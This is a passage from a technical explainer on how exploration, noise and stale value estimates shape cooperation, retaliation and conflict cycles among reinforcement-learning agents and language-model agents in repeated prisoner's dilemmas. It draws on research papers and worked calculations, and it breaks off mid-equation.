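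The table starts with defection as the greedy action in every state, but its values are optimistic, with some estimates higher than any reward the agents currently receive. In the proof without exploration, both players defect round after round, and the value of defecting after DD sinks toward the actual return from mutual defection. When it drops below the untested value of cooperating after DD, both players switch to cooperation in that state. They still defect after CC, so they now alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. This lowers the value of defecting after CC until cooperation looks better there too. The players then follow Pavlov, cooperating after CC and DD and defecting after CD and DC.

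The players do not learn to punish in this sequence. Two players with the same table and no exploration always make the same move as each other, so CD and DC never occur. The rule to defect in those states is left over from the initial table, but it works as a punishment once a player explores. A researcher who finds a retaliatory rule in a learned policy therefore cannot assume that the agents learned it, whether from being exploited or in some other way.

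With exploration, Bertrand and colleagues prove a weaker version of the result, in which the players very probably reach either Pavlov or the alternating policy that comes before it if the exploration and learning rates are small enough. They also ran 100 simulations of 2,000 rounds for each of many combinations of the two rates. At an exploration rate of 0.2, no run produced cooperation. (Their rate is the probability of taking the non-greedy action, which is e here. Under the usual definition, it would be ε = 0.4.) They attribute this to Pavlov ceasing to be self-sustaining when exploration is too frequent. Part of the reason is that exploration weakens the link between a move and its punishment. Against a Pavlov partner after mutual cooperation, defecting raises the chance that the partner's next greedy action is to defect from 5% to 95% when e is 0.05, but only from 20% to 80% when e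 is 0.2.

Even with negligible exploration, Pavlov sustains itself only if the discount factor γ is greater than (T − R)/(R − P), because a defector gains T − R now and loses R − P in the next round. With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this ratio is 1, and γ has to be below 1. A discounting learner therefore gains by defecting on a Pavlov partner, and two such learners can't be expected to stay at Pavlov. In their experiments, Bertrand and colleagues use payoffs for which a discount factor of 0.6 is enough. They name the shared table as the main limitation of their proof. In earlier simulations with separate tables, players mostly played Pavlov but kept moving between strategies.

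In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared Q-learners, each with its own table, with human players in a prisoner's dilemma. The game paid 50 for defecting on a cooperator, 25 for mutual defection, 12 for cooperating with a defector, and 32, 40 or 48 for mutual cooperation. The discount factor ranged from 0.5 to 0.95. For each setting, the researchers trained 1,000 pairs of learners, with exploration fading over time, then observed the trained policies for 1,000 rounds with learning switched off. The human data came from earlier laboratory experiments and new sessions with 240 people.

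Under the baseline settings, people cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve versions of the game, and significantly more in eight. But people relied on the punishment strategies that work worst under noise. In the versions most favourable to cooperation, tit-for-tat and grim trigger made up 83–95% of human strategies. The algorithms almost never learned grim trigger. They learned some tit-for-tat, a good deal of Pavlov, and a strategy called win-shift-lose-shift, which cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round.

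Two players using win-shift-lose-shift alternate between CC and DD forever. Neither is retaliating, although to an observer cooperation seems to keep breaking down. Each player defects after mutual cooperation, but it would also have defected if the other had defected. Each cooperates after mutual defection, although it would have defected if the other had cooperated. The cycle continues without exploration. Win-shift-lose-shift is also the intermediate policy in the proof by Bertrand and colleagues, so learners in this cycle may have stopped exploring before they reached Pavlov. Kasberger and colleagues give a similar account, in which both learners happen to switch to cooperation after DD at about the same time, the high payoff reinforces the switch, and fading exploration then leaves the policy in place.

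In the versions with high discount factors and rewards, Pavlov became more common as exploration during training increased, and it was the most common strategy at the higher levels of exploration. With the exploration probability kept at or above 5%, win-shift-lose-shift became less frequent but did not disappear. Exploration early in training lets agents learn what each response is worth, whereas heavy exploration that never stops weakens the punishment itself. This difference in amount and timing reconciles the rise of Pavlov with the finding that exploration makes it harder to reach.

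More exploration did not help the learners cooperate when the payoff for mutual cooperation was only 32. With a discount factor of 0.95 and the most exploration, 92% of them always defected. By the condition above, Pavlov is not an equilibrium in this version, although Kasberger and colleagues write that it is. A defector gains 18 points and loses only 7 in the next round, so the learners had an incentive to avoid Pavlov.

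The strategies also depended on whom the agents trained with. When Kasberger and colleagues rematched learners within larger groups, win-shift-lose-shift disappeared and grim trigger became the dominant form of cooperation. Such agents would cooperate as long as none of them explored. If their designers later turned exploration back on, a single exploratory defection could end that cooperation, as the grim trigger row of the table suggests.

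### When many agents explore

So far, only two agents could defect by exploring. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Savani and Tuyls, 2019) discusses the "alter-exploration problem", in which an agent's learning suffers because other agents explore. If each of n agents explores independently with probability ε, the chance that at least one explores in a given round is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. The last column of the table excludes random choices that match the greedy action.

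| Number of agents | Somebody explores (ε = 0.1) | Somebody departs from the greedy action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% |
| 50 | 99% | 92% |

In a group of ten agents that each cooperate only after a round in which everyone cooperated, cooperation would last two and a half rounds on average. Matching the ten-round average of a pair would require cutting ε from 0.1 to about 0.02. An exploration rate that is harmless in a two-player test can therefore produce near-constant conflict in a larger population of the same agents.

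Exploration can spoil learning even when the agents have identical interests. Palmer and colleagues use a team game in which both players score 11 if both choose action A, and both lose 30 if one chooses A while the other chooses B. Against a partner who picks among the three actions at random, A averages −6.3. Action C, which never scores more than 6, averages 1.7 for one player and 3.7 for the other because the game is slightly asymmetric. A learner whose partner explores a lot early on will avoid A, even though the partner would never deliberately choose B against A.

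Hysteretic Q-learning is a remedy that resembles generosity but changes the learning rule instead of the strategy. It uses a smaller learning rate when results are worse than expected than when they are better. In the worked example from the start, one defection lowered the value of cooperation by 0.25, which took five cooperative rounds to repair. If the learning rate for worse-than-expected results were 0.02 instead of 0.1, the loss would be 0.05, and one cooperative round would repair it. However, researchers developed this method for teams that share a reward. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would also keep an agent cooperating for longer with a partner that really was exploiting it.

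### Telling an accident from a change of policy

A forgiving agent treats all defections alike, but it could do better if it could tell which ones were accidents. *Accident or Intention* (Au and Nau, 2006) explains how DBS, which placed third in the noisy competition of 2005, tries to identify them.

DBS initially assumes that its partner plays tit-for-tat and looks for fixed rules in the partner's behaviour. If the partner responds to the same situation in the same way several times in a row, DBS adopts that response as a rule. When a move breaks a rule, DBS keeps the rule but starts counting violations. A single move that fits the rule resets the count to zero. DBS concludes that the partner has changed its strategy only when the count exceeds a threshold, which was 4 in the best version.

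The threshold has to be fairly high because consecutive accidents are likely over a long game. The competition reversed 10% of moves, and Au and Nau calculate that a game of 200 rounds had an 84% chance of containing two accidents in consecutive rounds. The probability of five in a row, at a given point in the game, is only one in 100,000. Because DBS waits for the fifth violation, it almost never treats a series of accidents as a change in the partner's strategy. When the partner really has changed, though, the delay leaves DBS open to exploitation for a few rounds.

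The best version of DBS reached mutual cooperation with ordinary opponents in 54% of rounds, compared with 33% for tit-for-tat. Its lead in overall score was smaller, at about 408 points a game to 388, or a tenth of a point per round. A strategy that retaliates only after two defections in a row cooperated about as often as DBS but lost more points to defectors and finished 30th.

As its designers point out, DBS cannot distinguish a partner that defects by accident from a "hypocrite" that usually plays tit-for-tat but occasionally defects on purpose, because each return to good behaviour resets the count. DBS also works best against partners that follow fixed rules, as most of the programs in the competition did. A learning partner explores and changes its policy, so a broken rule may be an accident, a permanent change or part of a change still under way.

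*Towards cooperation in learning games*, by Clifton and Riché, deals with this harder case. Its agent, learning tit-for-tat, tests whether its partner is learning in a cooperative way, rather than whether the partner's last move was cooperative. The agent trains one policy to maximize the players' combined reward and another, used for punishment, to minimize the partner's reward. It also keeps two models of the partner. One assumes that the partner is learning to maximize the combined reward and uses Boltzmann exploration, at a temperature the agent has to estimate. The other is a flexible model fitted to the partner's observed behavior.

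After each 20-round episode, the agent compares how well the two models fit the partner's recent actions. If the cooperative model fits clearly worse, the agent punishes for one episode. The comparison explicitly allows for exploration, because a surprising move counts for little when the estimated temperature is high. The agent also announces that it is punishing, and a partner of the same type neither punishes back nor learns from that episode. Punishment between two such agents therefore cannot set off further retaliation. The designers built in this safeguard, and it works only if both agents respect the announcement.

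In tests with payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, pairs of these agents learned to cooperate. Deciding how much evidence an agent should require before punishing is a version of the forgiveness problem. Over 4,000 rounds, two agents with a low standard of evidence averaged −1.28 and −1.20, while two with a high standard averaged −1.11 each. The difference is consistent with the first pair punishing each other by mistake more often, but it is only suggestive because the standard errors were as large as 0.1. The agent with the high standard did worse against a program built to exploit it, averaging −1.41 to the exploiter's −0.98.

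Clifton and Riché also had to keep their agent from mistaking cooperation for defection in a second game, where players walk across a grid to collect coins. Several routes to a coin may be equally short, but the agent's value estimates for them differ slightly by chance. At a low temperature, Boltzmann exploration magnifies these differences, and the model assigns one route a very high probability. A cooperative partner that takes another equally good route then looks like a defector. To prevent this, Clifton and Riché treated nearly equal values as equal.

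Enabling agents to judge intentions in this way removes many echoes, but it also lets them misjudge a partner, which a plain Q-learner cannot do. When such an agent punishes a cooperative partner, it does so because it has wrongly rejected the hypothesis that the partner is cooperating. Without the announcements, two such agents could sustain each other's suspicions and fall into something close to a true misperception spiral.

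### Language-model agents under noise

Agents built on large language models also behave somewhat randomly, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and samples one. It usually computes the probabilities with the same exponential formula as Boltzmann exploration, including a parameter also called temperature, but sampling and exploration are different.

A Q-learner departs from its greedy action to learn, and it updates its values with the result. A deployed language model normally does not change its weights after a move, so it gains no lasting knowledge from a random defection, although sampling does serve as exploration during reinforcement learning. The model also may not have a preferred action for sampling to depart from. If it defects 5% of the time after a peaceful history and 60% of the time after a betrayal, those probabilities are its policy. A sampled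 defection is therefore not an implementation error, but an experimenter can create one by reversing the model's chosen move.

Sampling also affects the reasoning a model writes before it moves. A word sampled by chance early on can lead the model to argue for defection. The log then contains an apparent motive, though a second sample from the same prompt might have produced the opposite one. The defection also stays in the history that the model reads before its next move, so its effects can persist in a way that those of an independent exploratory draw do not.

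Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies, then converted these into programs that played 1,000-round games. This avoided sampling during play. In some games, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed. Most of the strategies written to be cooperative or neutral began by cooperating and then broadly followed tit-for-tat.

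Noise affected the strategies roughly as the mathematics predicts. With the basic prompt, pairs of GPT-4o's cooperative strategies fell from 3.00 points a round to 2.62, and Claude's fell from 2.99 to 2.07. Two plain tit-for-tat players would have earned 2.25, so GPT-4o's strategies must have been somewhat forgiving, while Claude's did worse than tit-for-tat. When the prompt described the game as a real-world situation, noise raised the scores of pairs of Claude's aggressive strategies from 1.64 to 2.19, probably because accidental cooperation broke up long stretches of mutual defection. Both models are now old, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the method of separating added noise from the strategy still works.

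When language models choose each move themselves, the damage from a single defection depends on how they react to it. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 tended to be unforgiving after one defection. Such an agent resembles grim trigger, so one accidental defection could end cooperation for the rest of the game.

The amount of history an agent sees may also matter. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied the number of past rounds shown to language-model agents from none to 80 and reports that longer recall erodes cooperation. Noise gives one reason to expect this, because a longer history is more likely to contain an accidental defection. If a partner slips in 5% of rounds, the last three rounds include at least one slip 14% of the time, and the last 80 include one 98% of the time. Tit-for-tat responds only to the previous round, but a model shown a long history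 can retaliate for a defection many rounds after it happened.

A language model's defections may not be replies to its partner's moves. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play 10,000 ten-round games, each model against itself. A model's next move generally depended more on its own last move than on its partner's, so a model that keeps defecting after a provocation may partly be repeating itself. Han and colleagues also found that multiplying all payoffs by the same number, which leaves the strategic problem unchanged, substantially altered how often the models cooperated, increasing cooperation in some and reducing it in others. They warn that ten rounds are too few to identify a strategy, because several strategies often prescribe the same moves.

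Their experimental software could also produce defections, because it recorded one whenever a model gave three unreadable answers in a row. The researchers required that this happen in no more than 2% of decisions, and they note that it can only lower the measured rate of cooperation. But at the full 2%, about a third of the ten-round games would contain at least one defection that neither model chose. Like Payne's accidents, these errors go in only one direction, and errors of that kind push tit-for-tat players into permanent defection.

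Unlike a Q-learner, a language-model agent can say that its defection was an accident. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional*, retell a First World War story in which a salvo landed near British troops during an informal truce. A German soldier climbed onto his parapet and shouted an apology, blaming the Prussian artillery. In their view, the apology worked because it was consistent with how his unit had behaved until then. They doubt that any communication protocol could reliably identify accidents among agents that do not fully trust each other. An agent that defected on purpose can send the same message. *From Apology to Action* (2026) tests this kind of exchange with four recent language models. The agents decide whether to apologize, each sees the other's decision before choosing its next move, and the experimenters check whether an agent that apologizes goes on to cooperate.

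## Conflict cycles between learners that have no memory

Memoryless learners can't base a move on their partner's last one, but pairs of them still go through long spells of mutual cooperation, mutual defection and one-sided exploitation, and they switch roles as exploiter and victim. These spells arise because each agent is learning about a partner that is still learning too.

### The moving target

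Q-learning's value estimates are guaranteed to converge to the correct values if the environment stays the same, the agent keeps trying every action, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. A second learner breaks the first condition, because an action's reward depends on the partner's policy, which keeps changing. This non-stationarity creates the moving-target problem, in which the partner's policy, and with it the value of an action, has changed by the time the agent has learned that value.

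*Dynamic Analysis of Multiagent Q-learning with ε-greedy Exploration* (Gomes and Kowalczyk, 2009) gives an example with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agents care only about the next payoff, and ε is 0.4, so each plays its greedy action in 80% of rounds. Agent 1 starts out preferring cooperation and agent 2 prefers defection. Against a partner that cooperates 80% of the time, defection earns agent 2 an average of 4.2 and cooperation earns it 2.4, so its two values start moving toward those numbers. Agent 1 does badly and switches to defection after a little over 20 rounds, when agent 2's value for defection has reached about 3.7. Defection now earns agent 2 an average of only 1.8 and cooperation 0.6, so both of its values start to fall, although its policy has not changed.

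That pair ends up in mutual defection and stays there. With less exploration and different starting values, the target can go on moving indefinitely.

### Peace, war, domination and rebellion

*Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration* (Wunder, Littman and Babes, 2010) gives an early account of such a case. Its prisoner's dilemma gives a player 4 for defecting on a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Both agents use the ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.1. They ignore the future (γ = 0), so each value estimates only an action's next payoff.

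To make the mathematics manageable, Wunder and colleagues let the learning rate shrink toward zero. Luck then averages out, and each value moves smoothly toward the action's average payoff, at a speed proportional to how often the agent plays that action. The averages depend on what the partner currently prefers:

| Partner's greedy action | Average payoff from cooperating | Average payoff from defecting |
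|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2.85 | 3.85 |
| Defect | 0.15 | 1.15 |

An agent plays its greedy action in 95% of rounds and the other action in 5%. When the two actions' values are equally far from their targets, the greedy action's value therefore moves 19 times as fast.

Play passes through four phases, which Wunder and colleagues name after human conflict. In the first, peaceful cooperation, both agents prefer to cooperate, and the value of cooperation settles near 2.85. Defection would earn 3.85, but the agents try it so rarely that its value climbs slowly. If that value starts at 2.14 and the learning rate is 0.01, it takes about 1,100 rounds to overtake the value of cooperation. Halving ε to 0.05 increases this to about 2,300 rounds. The time these agents spend cooperating grows in proportion to 1/ε.

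Aggressive war starts when one agent's value for defection overtakes its value for cooperation. This agent, A, now defects in 95% of rounds. B is still cooperating and earns an average of 0.15, so its value for cooperation collapses and it starts defecting too. Defection now earns each agent only 1.15, so its value drops quickly until neither agent clearly favors either action.

In the third phase, domination, each agent's values for its two actions are almost equal. The agent plays the action with the higher value, and that value then drops below the other. Play alternates between mutual cooperation and A defecting on B. According to Wunder and colleagues, B has to defect twice to cancel what A gained by defecting on it, and then both cooperate again.

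The value updates alone produce this pattern, though in a log it would look a lot like measured punishment followed by a reconciliation. Suppose A's value for defection is 2.2. A payoff of 4 raises it by 1.8 times the learning rate, and a payoff of 1 lowers it by 1.2 times the learning rate. One round of mutual defection is therefore not enough to undo the gain, but two rounds are.

B's values keep falling during this phase. When they reach a little above 2.1, B starts to prefer defection against either of A's moves, and the fourth phase, rebellion, begins. At that level a payoff of 1 no longer lowers the value of defection much, and the payoffs of 4 that B gets whenever A cooperates keep it from falling. B's steady defection lowers A's values. In the run that Wunder and colleagues plot, rebellion is brief and both agents then return to peaceful cooperation. The cycle starts again, but it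 never repeats exactly because the system is chaotic.

Why doesn't the war become permanent? Take an agent whose two values are tied at some number Q while both agents prefer defection. Both values are falling, defection's at a rate of 0.95(Q − 1.15) and cooperation's at 0.05(Q − 0.15). Defection stays on top only if it falls more slowly:

0.95(Q − 1.15) < 0.05(Q − 0.15), which gives Q < 1.085/0.9 ≈ 1.21

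At Q = 2, defection loses value almost nine times as fast as cooperation, so learners that both defect soon stop preferring defection. If Q is below 1.21, mutual defection continues indefinitely.

A similar calculation shows when peace has to end. If both agents prefer cooperation and the values are tied at Q, both are rising. Defection catches up if

0.05(3.85 − Q) ≥ 0.95(2.85 − Q), which gives Q ≥ 2.515/0.9 ≈ 2.79

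Between 1.21 and 2.79, mutual defection undermines itself and mutual cooperation gains the advantage. But cooperation raises its own value toward 2.85, which is above the upper threshold, so it can't last either. In Gomes and Kowalczyk's example, which has heavier exploration, the same formulas make defection permanent below 2.2 and end lasting cooperation at 1.8. Because the lower threshold is now above the upper one, there is no range in which cooperation can recover from mutual defection, and their agents end up defecting, as expected.

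Wunder and colleagues' agents averaged about 2.75 and 2.45 points a round, not far below the 3 for unbroken cooperation. For comparison, the researchers also paired two learners that gradually adjust their probability of defecting in whichever direction raises their expected payoff. These settled on permanent defection and earned 1.0 each. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the single-round game, so it is the right baseline, and the cycle is an improvement on it rather than a breakdown of cooperation. The cycling agents would also have ended in permanent defection if their starting values had been low.

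A single exploratory defection can start an echo but not this war, because the model averages out luck. Exploration affects this war by setting how quickly each value is updated.

### Stale values

All of these phases depend on the agent learning about its two actions at different speeds. The value of an action that the agent rarely plays reflects how the partner behaved some time ago.

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) shows the effect of this in a game where two players each decide whether to put $2 into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. With g = 1.8, both get $3.60 if they both invest and $2 if neither does. If only one invests, the investor gets $1.80 and the other player gets $3.80. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which a player gains only $0.20 by defecting on a cooperator.

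Banchio and Mantegazza's simulated ε-greedy learners mostly cooperated when g was high, with unpredictable but recurring bouts of defection. They point out that retaliatory strategies can't explain these cycles, because the learners have no memory of past play. Instead, exploration gradually raises one agent's estimate of the value of defection until that agent switches, and the other soon follows. Both now defect nearly all the time, so their estimates for defection fall sharply. They rarely try cooperating, so their estimates for cooperation stay close to what they were when both cooperated. Cooperation soon looks better to both agents, and they return to it more or less together.

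Neither agent spends long enough cooperating with a defector to learn how little reward that brings. Banchio and Mantegazza call the resulting link between the two agents' estimates "spontaneous coupling". By their formula, when g = 1.8, ε = 0.1 and the agents have identical starting values, cooperation is the preferred action about 99% of the time. Permanent defection would become the only possible outcome only if exploration rose to about 67%.

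They also identify a change to the algorithm that removes the cycles. After each round, the agent updates the values of both actions, using for the unplayed action the payoff it would have earned against the partner's actual move. Defection always earns more against that move, so the agent learns to defect. This is good evidence about the cause of the cycles, since the change leaves the game and the agents' lack of memory as they were. It is a poor remedy, though, because it ends the cycles by making defection permanent. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that updating the values of all actions equally leads agents to their dominant strategies in any game where every player has one.

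Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that in a class of games including the prisoner's dilemma, memoryless Q-learners end up at the equilibrium (mutual defection, in this case) if they keep exploring for long enough. As the exploration rate goes to zero, so does the long-run share of time they spend anywhere else. The moves may cycle, but each time the agents turn to defection and then abandon it, its estimated value ends up lower than before, so any initial overestimate gradually disappears.

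Exploration works against this erosion, because an agent that tries defection on a cooperating partner gets a high payoff and again inflates its estimate of defection's value. Learning then resembles a random walk that ends at the equilibrium. The time needed to get there grows faster than exponentially as the discount factor rises, so a researcher may never see the agents reach it. When Xu and Zhao stopped at least one agent from exploring unprofitable actions, the agents reached the equilibrium in a manageable time.

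Xu and Zhao's result seems to contradict Wunder and colleagues, who found that less exploration means more cooperation. The results probably differ because they take different limits. Wunder and colleagues shrink the learning rate first, which rules out the effect of unlucky runs of payoffs. Xu and Zhao keep the learning rate fixed and wait as long as necessary, so a sufficiently unlucky run will eventually push the values down to where defection sustains itself. Real experiments have a fixed learning rate and a limited number of rounds, and may show either pattern. It would be safer to call an ε-greedy cycle long-lived than permanent.

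### Boltzmann exploration and a cycle that lasts

Under the ε-greedy rule, an agent plays its less-favored action in at least ε/2 of rounds, which limits how stale a value can get. Boltzmann exploration has no such minimum. At a temperature of 1, an agent whose values are 12 points apart tries the lower one about once in 160,000 rounds.

Goll and colleagues studied pairs of memoryless Boltzmann learners with the standard payoffs, a temperature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01. They also built a deterministic model in which each action's value changes by its expected update, weighted by the agent's current probability of playing that action. The model can't predict the exact timing of a run, but it reproduces the overall pattern.

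In one simulated run with a discount factor of 0.8, the agents started with cooperation probabilities of 0.50 and 0.48 and values at or near zero. Defection earns a higher reward than cooperation, so its value rose faster and both agents cooperated less over time. Agent 2 had a slight head start and was the first to almost stop cooperating.

Against a partner that always defects, agent 1 gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Its value for defection moves toward 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, and its value for cooperation moves toward 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4. With the values one point apart, agent 1 cooperates in about 27% of rounds. Defecting against it then earns agent 2 about 2.1 points a round, so agent 2's values move toward about 10.4 for defection and 9.1 for cooperation.

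Agent 2 defects almost all the time because only its value for defection reaches its target. If both values did, it would cooperate in about 22% of rounds. The value of defection rises quickly, but the value of cooperation changes only when the agent cooperates, which it almost never does because that value is so low. With the value of defection already at 10.4, narrowing the gap between the two from 7 points to 6 would take about 13,000 rounds, and narrowing it from 6 to 5 would take another 6,000. Meanwhile, agent 2 earns nearly three times as much as agent 1.

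This lopsided arrangement, which had looked stable, broke down after about 70,000 steps. Agent 2's value for cooperation had caught up enough for agent 2 to cooperate more often. That made defection more profitable for agent 1, whose value for defection rose fast while its value for cooperation lagged. Agent 1's cooperation rate dropped to almost zero, and agent 2's targets fell from 10.4 and 9.1 toward 5 and 4. Agent 2 was constantly updating its value for defection, so that value fell quickly. This closed the gap between its two values, and its cooperation rate rose sharply. Agent 1 was now defecting on a partner that often cooperated. The same process then happened in reverse, somewhat faster, and the agents kept trading places from then on.

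In a second run, the agents started out cooperating with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. They appeared to settle on mutual cooperation, which lasted about two million steps because their values for defection were out of date. Unbroken cooperation at 3 points a round is worth 15 at this discount factor, while defecting once against a cooperator and then returning to cooperation would be worth 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17. Each agent's value for defection was far below 17, and because the agents hardly ever defected, they corrected it only slowly. Eventually the rare exploratory defections raised it far enough that the pair fell into the same lopsided phase as in the first run and then began to oscillate.

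Goll and colleagues call such phases metastable, meaning that they last a long time but are not equilibria. The phases depend heavily on the starting values and did not occur when all of these were around 25, the highest level the payoffs allow. With a discount factor of 0.97, the deterministic model has a cooperative phase that outlasts any feasible simulation, although the equations show that it is not an equilibrium.

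The model has one balance point, where each agent cooperates in about 22.7% of rounds. The discount factor does not affect its location, because it adds the same amount to the value of each action, but it does affect whether the agents can stay there. Below a discount factor of about 0.75, a pair that drifts away from the balance point spirals back in. Above that, the pair moves away from the balance point and settles into a repeating cycle around it, a change known as a Neimark-Sacker bifurcation. A pair that gets knocked off the cycle returns to it. In the model, only pairs that start out perfectly symmetric avoid the cycle, and in practice random exploration would disturb that symmetry.

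The discount factor matters partly because it affects how far the targets move. When a partner goes from never cooperating to cooperating 27% of the time, the target for defection rises from 1 to 2.1 if the agent ignores the future, and from 5 to 10.4 with a discount factor of 0.8. The value that the agent updates frequently keeps up with its target, while the other falls several points behind. At a temperature of 1, a few points make the difference between cooperating in a fifth of rounds and hardly ever cooperating. This is an odd result for a game with only one state, where an agent's move does not change its later options. Goll and colleagues note that it is debatable whether such a game needs a discount factor.

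An earlier paper, *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, rules out such cycles for agents that try their actions over an interval and then update every value using the average payoff. It proves that these agents must converge to a resting point with any amount of exploration, and suggests that the cycles in a previous report were actually slow convergence. The proof does not cover ordinary updating, which most people who run Q-learning use. The paper notes in a footnote that rarely played actions could cause problems under ordinary updating, and Goll and colleagues found that they do. In their comparison, the models with equal updating settled within a few hundred steps.

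### What the moves alone would suggest

The agents have no memory, but someone who had only their moves could interpret both runs as if they remembered something about each other. A convincing story about the first run would be that agent 2 exploits agent 1 for 70,000 rounds, while agent 1 puts up with it and keeps offering to cooperate. When agent 2 finally softens, agent 1 defects almost constantly, apparently to get even, and a long feud follows in which each takes advantage of the other's concessions. The second run would look like two million rounds of trust that ended in betrayal.

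These agents' responses to a single move do not fit the stories of retaliation. A Boltzmann learner that has just cooperated is only very slightly more likely to defect next if its partner defected. If the learner has just defected, its value for defection ends up 0.04 lower when its partner also defected than when its partner cooperated, so it is slightly more likely to cooperate after a partner's defection than after a partner's cooperation. An agent that defects most of the time therefore does the opposite of retaliating, on average.

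It can be badly misleading to test for retaliation across a whole log by comparing how often an agent defects after its partner defects with how often it defects after its partner cooperates. For example, two memoryless agents might spend half their time in a peaceful phase, each defecting in 5% of rounds, and half in a conflict phase, each defecting in 95%. They enter and leave each phase together, roughly as Banchio and Mantegazza's learners do.

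| Part of the log | Defects after partner defects | Defects after partner cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful phase only | 5% | 5% |
| War only | 95% | 95% |
| Whole log | 90.5% | 9.5% |

A tit-for-tat player that explores in 5% of rounds would defect 95% of the time after its partner defects and 5% of the time after its partner cooperates. Over the whole log, two agents that never respond to anything look almost the same as committed retaliators. The partner's last defection predicts the agent's next one only because both tend to happen in phases of mutual defection. Splitting the log by phase removes this misleading resemblance, but in a real log the analyst has to decide where the phases begin and end. The agents are out of step in cycles like those of Goll and colleagues, so the whole-log comparison would be distorted in some other way.

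The agents influence each other through their payoffs, and agent 1 swings to defection because agent 2 has become more cooperative. Goll and colleagues recommend inspecting all of the values as well as the policy to catch such a shift as it builds, since during a metastable phase the only visible drift may be in the value of an action the agent hardly ever takes.

### Learners with memory

Nearly all of this theory concerns agents with only two numbers each, and few people would build such an agent for a repeated game. Do the conflict cycles disappear once agents can remember the last round?

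Goll's (2026) thesis, *Analysis of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from a Statistical Physics Perspective*, extends the work on memoryless learners and reports both metastable phases and oscillations in Q-learners that condition on the last joint action.

Memory can make value estimates more outdated, because a learner with eight values spreads its experience over more of them. For example, if two ε-greedy agents with ε = 0.1 both play Pavlov, each is in the state where it cooperated and its partner defected in just under 5% of rounds. Pavlov prescribes defection there, so the agent cooperates in only 5% of those cases. It updates the value of cooperating in that state about once in 420 rounds, whereas a memoryless agent with the same ε updates the value of its less-favored action about once in 20. If the partner's policy changes in the meantime, the agent could keep using an outdated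 estimate for a long time.

Meylahn and Schäfer study learners that remember one round and also never settle. They reason that a pair is most likely to abandon a strategy in the state where the two values are closest, since random fluctuations can most easily reverse their order there. Comparing the smallest gaps for Pavlov and permanent defection gives a formula for how high the discount factor must be for Pavlov to be more stable. They tested how well the formula predicts whether cooperation or defection dominates, using 13,680 combinations of settings and runs of 200 million rounds. It scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5.

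For the payoffs that Wunder and colleagues used, with ε = 0.1, the formula requires a discount factor of about 1.3. No discount factor can be that high, so the formula predicts that learners with memory would mostly defect in this game. Memoryless learners cooperated most of the time, so memory does not necessarily make learners more cooperative. The comparison is loose, though, because the memoryless learners had a vanishingly small learning rate.

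Slow transitions also occur when learners have memory. With low learning and exploration rates, Meylahn and Schäfer's runs from different starting values still had not converged to the same mix of strategies after 200 million rounds. A researcher who stopped one of these runs after two million rounds could easily mistake a temporary phase for the final outcome.

An agent that remembers the last round, however, can learn to punish. Two such agents can have a cycle of real retaliation, a cycle caused by stale values, or a mixture in which drifting values keep switching them between punishing and non-punishing strategies. Memory can also help learners escape these cycles entirely. Bertrand and colleagues prove that learners can reach Pavlov, although the players in their proof share a table, which keeps them from getting out of step with each other.

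The learning algorithm probably matters at least as much as memory. Agents that collect a large batch of rounds under a fixed policy before updating get closer to the equal-updating case. Goll and colleagues cite work in which the model with equal updating matched actual behavior when batches contained roughly 1,000 to 10,000 rounds, but not when they were much smaller. Wunder and colleagues' comparison included gradual learners, which adjust a policy directly and keep no action values, and these went straight to mutual defection. The results above therefore apply most clearly to agents that learn action values online, one round at a time. They don't apply to language-model agents with fixed weights. If such an agent gets into a cycle, the cause must be its policy, the history it reads or the game. If several of them learn against each other during training, each again faces a non-stationary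 environment.

Goll and colleagues say remedies such as batches and frequency-adjusted learning rates treat the symptoms, because the partner keeps changing however the agent adjusts its own updates. They add that a public goods game with several players can produce similar behavior even when the agents ignore the future entirely. In other games, the payoffs leave the agents with no stable pair of actions, and equal updating alone probably would not stop the cycling.

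## Cycles in self-play and what exploration does to them

When two agents seem to take turns harming each other, the cycle may lie in their actions, in their policies or in the population they belong to. In an action cycle, the policies stay fixed and the moves repeat from round to round, as in an echo between two tit-for-tat players. In a policy cycle, the agents' probabilities of choosing each action drift during training and eventually return to their earlier values. In a population cycle, the mix of strategies changes because successful players leave more copies of themselves, even if no individual changes.

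An average defection rate doesn't show which kind of cycle occurred, or whether there was a cycle at all. Two tit-for-tat players caught in an echo would average 50% defection, since each defects every other round. Two learners whose defection rates swing slowly between 20% and 80% could have the same average, as would a population in which half the members always defect and the other half never do. Averaging over many training runs can also hide a policy cycle completely if the runs are out of step with one another.

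### Games in which every policy has a counter

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins a point from the other player if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. Either player can exploit any habit the other has, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads half the time. Rock-paper-scissors works the same way with three actions.

Replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology, describe what happens when both players keep adjusting. Each raises the probability of an action in proportion to that probability and to how far the action beats the player's average payoff. *Policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a policy directly in whatever direction raises reward, are close relatives, as *NashDreamer* (2026) explains. If the matcher chooses heads with probability x and the other player with probability y, the equations are

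dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4y − 2)

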